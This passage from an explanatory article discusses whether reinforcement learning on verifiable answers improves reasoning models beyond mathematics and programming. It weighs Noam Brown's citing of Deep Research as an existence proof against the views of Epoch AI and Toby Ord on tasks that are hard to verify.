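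The benchmarks with the smallest gains suggest a general objection, that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can improve models only at mathematics and programming. Brown replied in 2025 by pointing to Deep Research, an OpenAI product based on o3 that searches the web at length and writes a report. No simple test determines whether such a report is good, but people use the product a great deal. Brown told Latent Space that he considers it "an existence proof" that these models can succeed where rewards are hard to verify.

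The example refutes the strict form of the objection, but it is weaker evidence about how much the thinking contributes. A model could also search the web and write a report without thinking first, and Brown did not say how much worse readers would find that report. Many qualities of a report can be partly checked, such as whether a source exists and supports the claim, while a novel or a piece of advice has fewer qualities that can be checked.

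To train its 2025 olympiad model, which wrote proofs in ordinary language, OpenAI developed general techniques for tasks that are hard to verify, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expected the benefits to spread but to remain larger in mathematics and programming. Ord's essay for Forethought suggests that the benefits will appear in tasks that take people a long time and on which people do better by working methodically. Planning a conference fits that description better than choosing a name for it does, although neither has an answer that a program could check.
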